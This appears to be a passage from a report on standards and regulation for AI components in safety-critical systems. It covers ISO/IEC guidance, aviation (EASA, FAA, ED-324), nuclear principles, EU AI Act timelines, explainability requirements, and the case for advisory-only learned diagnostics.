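Most documents on learned components in safety systems are still guidance or drafts. The broadest, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. According to the report, a model can be transparent and complete enough to satisfy functional safety requirements when a known scientific relationship links its inputs to its output, but this is hard to show when no such relationship is known. A supervisor based on the loop's residuals is close to the first situation, and a deep network trained on raw vibration is in the second.

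A successor, TS 22440, is to turn this guidance into requirements. The German standards body DIN, on its project page *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 as a document to be used with existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will supply worked examples. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 extends the existing standards on malfunctions and performance limits to cover AI.

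In aviation, Bezzecchi and colleagues contrast a European approach that starts with standards and an American one that starts with applications. EASA will at first exclude learned components from the two highest of aviation's five assurance levels. Nor may a developer claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system, an argument that the maker of a diagnostic might find tempting. The FAA has worked case by case. One early case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, at the second-lowest level. (Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly a participant's account.)

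The industry's own standard for learned components in aircraft is numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the EU AI Act. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that requirements for particular domains are to follow.

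The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in 2024. The principles are guidance, so a nuclear operator still has to satisfy its national regulator's existing rules.

The AI Act imposes binding duties on high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them this year. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives separate dates for AI in critical infrastructure and for AI used as a safety component in a product. For cars, aircraft and trains, the act relies on each sector's laws to add the AI requirements.

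Machinery is no longer directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk regime. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, a critical commentary in Social Europe, objects that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI duties yet. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add them.

| Document | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024, guidance |
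| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation; voting and comments on the draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026 |
| EASA's detailed specifications | Proposed November 2025 |
| Joint nuclear principles | Published September 2024, guidance |
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
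| EU AI Act, safety components in products | Duties apply from 2 August 2028 |

According to Mondaq, high-risk systems already in service before these dates come under the act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If regulators decide that retraining counts as such a change, a plant would have a legal reason not to retrain an outdated classifier.

### What kind of explanation the rules ask for

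EASA sets the most detailed explainability requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it requires "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results. Engineers and auditors need enough information to trace and justify the model's behaviour, and pilots and other users need enough to interpret its output in time to act. Where nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures. The FAA asks that decisions be traceable to requirements and that people be able to understand or oversee them, so it could accept a model that people can supervise but not understand.

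The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. It also requires that the people overseeing these systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. The ISO/IEC report treats the degree of explainability as one risk factor among several.

EASA's definition of explainability concerns how the application reached its result, so a SHAP ranking might satisfy it without identifying the root cause. A safety case that depends on finding the root cause therefore has to include a separate claim that the diagnostic does so, supported by causal evidence.

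### Should learned diagnostics only advise?

Regulators have good reasons to start with systems that only advise. A pilot can ignore a poor altitude recommendation, so Collins and the FAA could work out what evidence a neural network needs without exposing anyone to much risk. In the cooling loop, an advisory system does not alter the shutdown or its tests, so several other protections would also have to fail before its mistakes hurt anyone.

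A plant can also keep most of the safety benefit without claiming credit for the supervisor. If the supervisor detects 60% of dangerous failures, staff repair them promptly and the yearly tests continue, the PFD falls from 4.4 × 10⁻³ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, whether or not the official calculation includes the supervisor. If the plant claims credit so that it can test only every 30 months, the longer interval cancels this reduction, and the plant does fewer tests but is no safer than it was without the supervisor.

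However, proof tests cost money and carry risks, such as a technician leaving a sensor disconnected afterwards. An owner who can't recover that cost may not buy the supervisor. Advice is also useless when nobody has time to act on it, and the human check on it is weaker than it looks on paper. EASA writes that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

A plant may label a tool "advisory" to avoid scrutiny while its staff come to depend on it. To support a formal claim that the supervisor detects 60% of stuck sensors, someone would at least have had to find the stuck sensors and count how many it missed. The safety case for an advisory tool should therefore list the inspections and tests that must continue, and treat the removal of any of them as a claim of credit for the tool.
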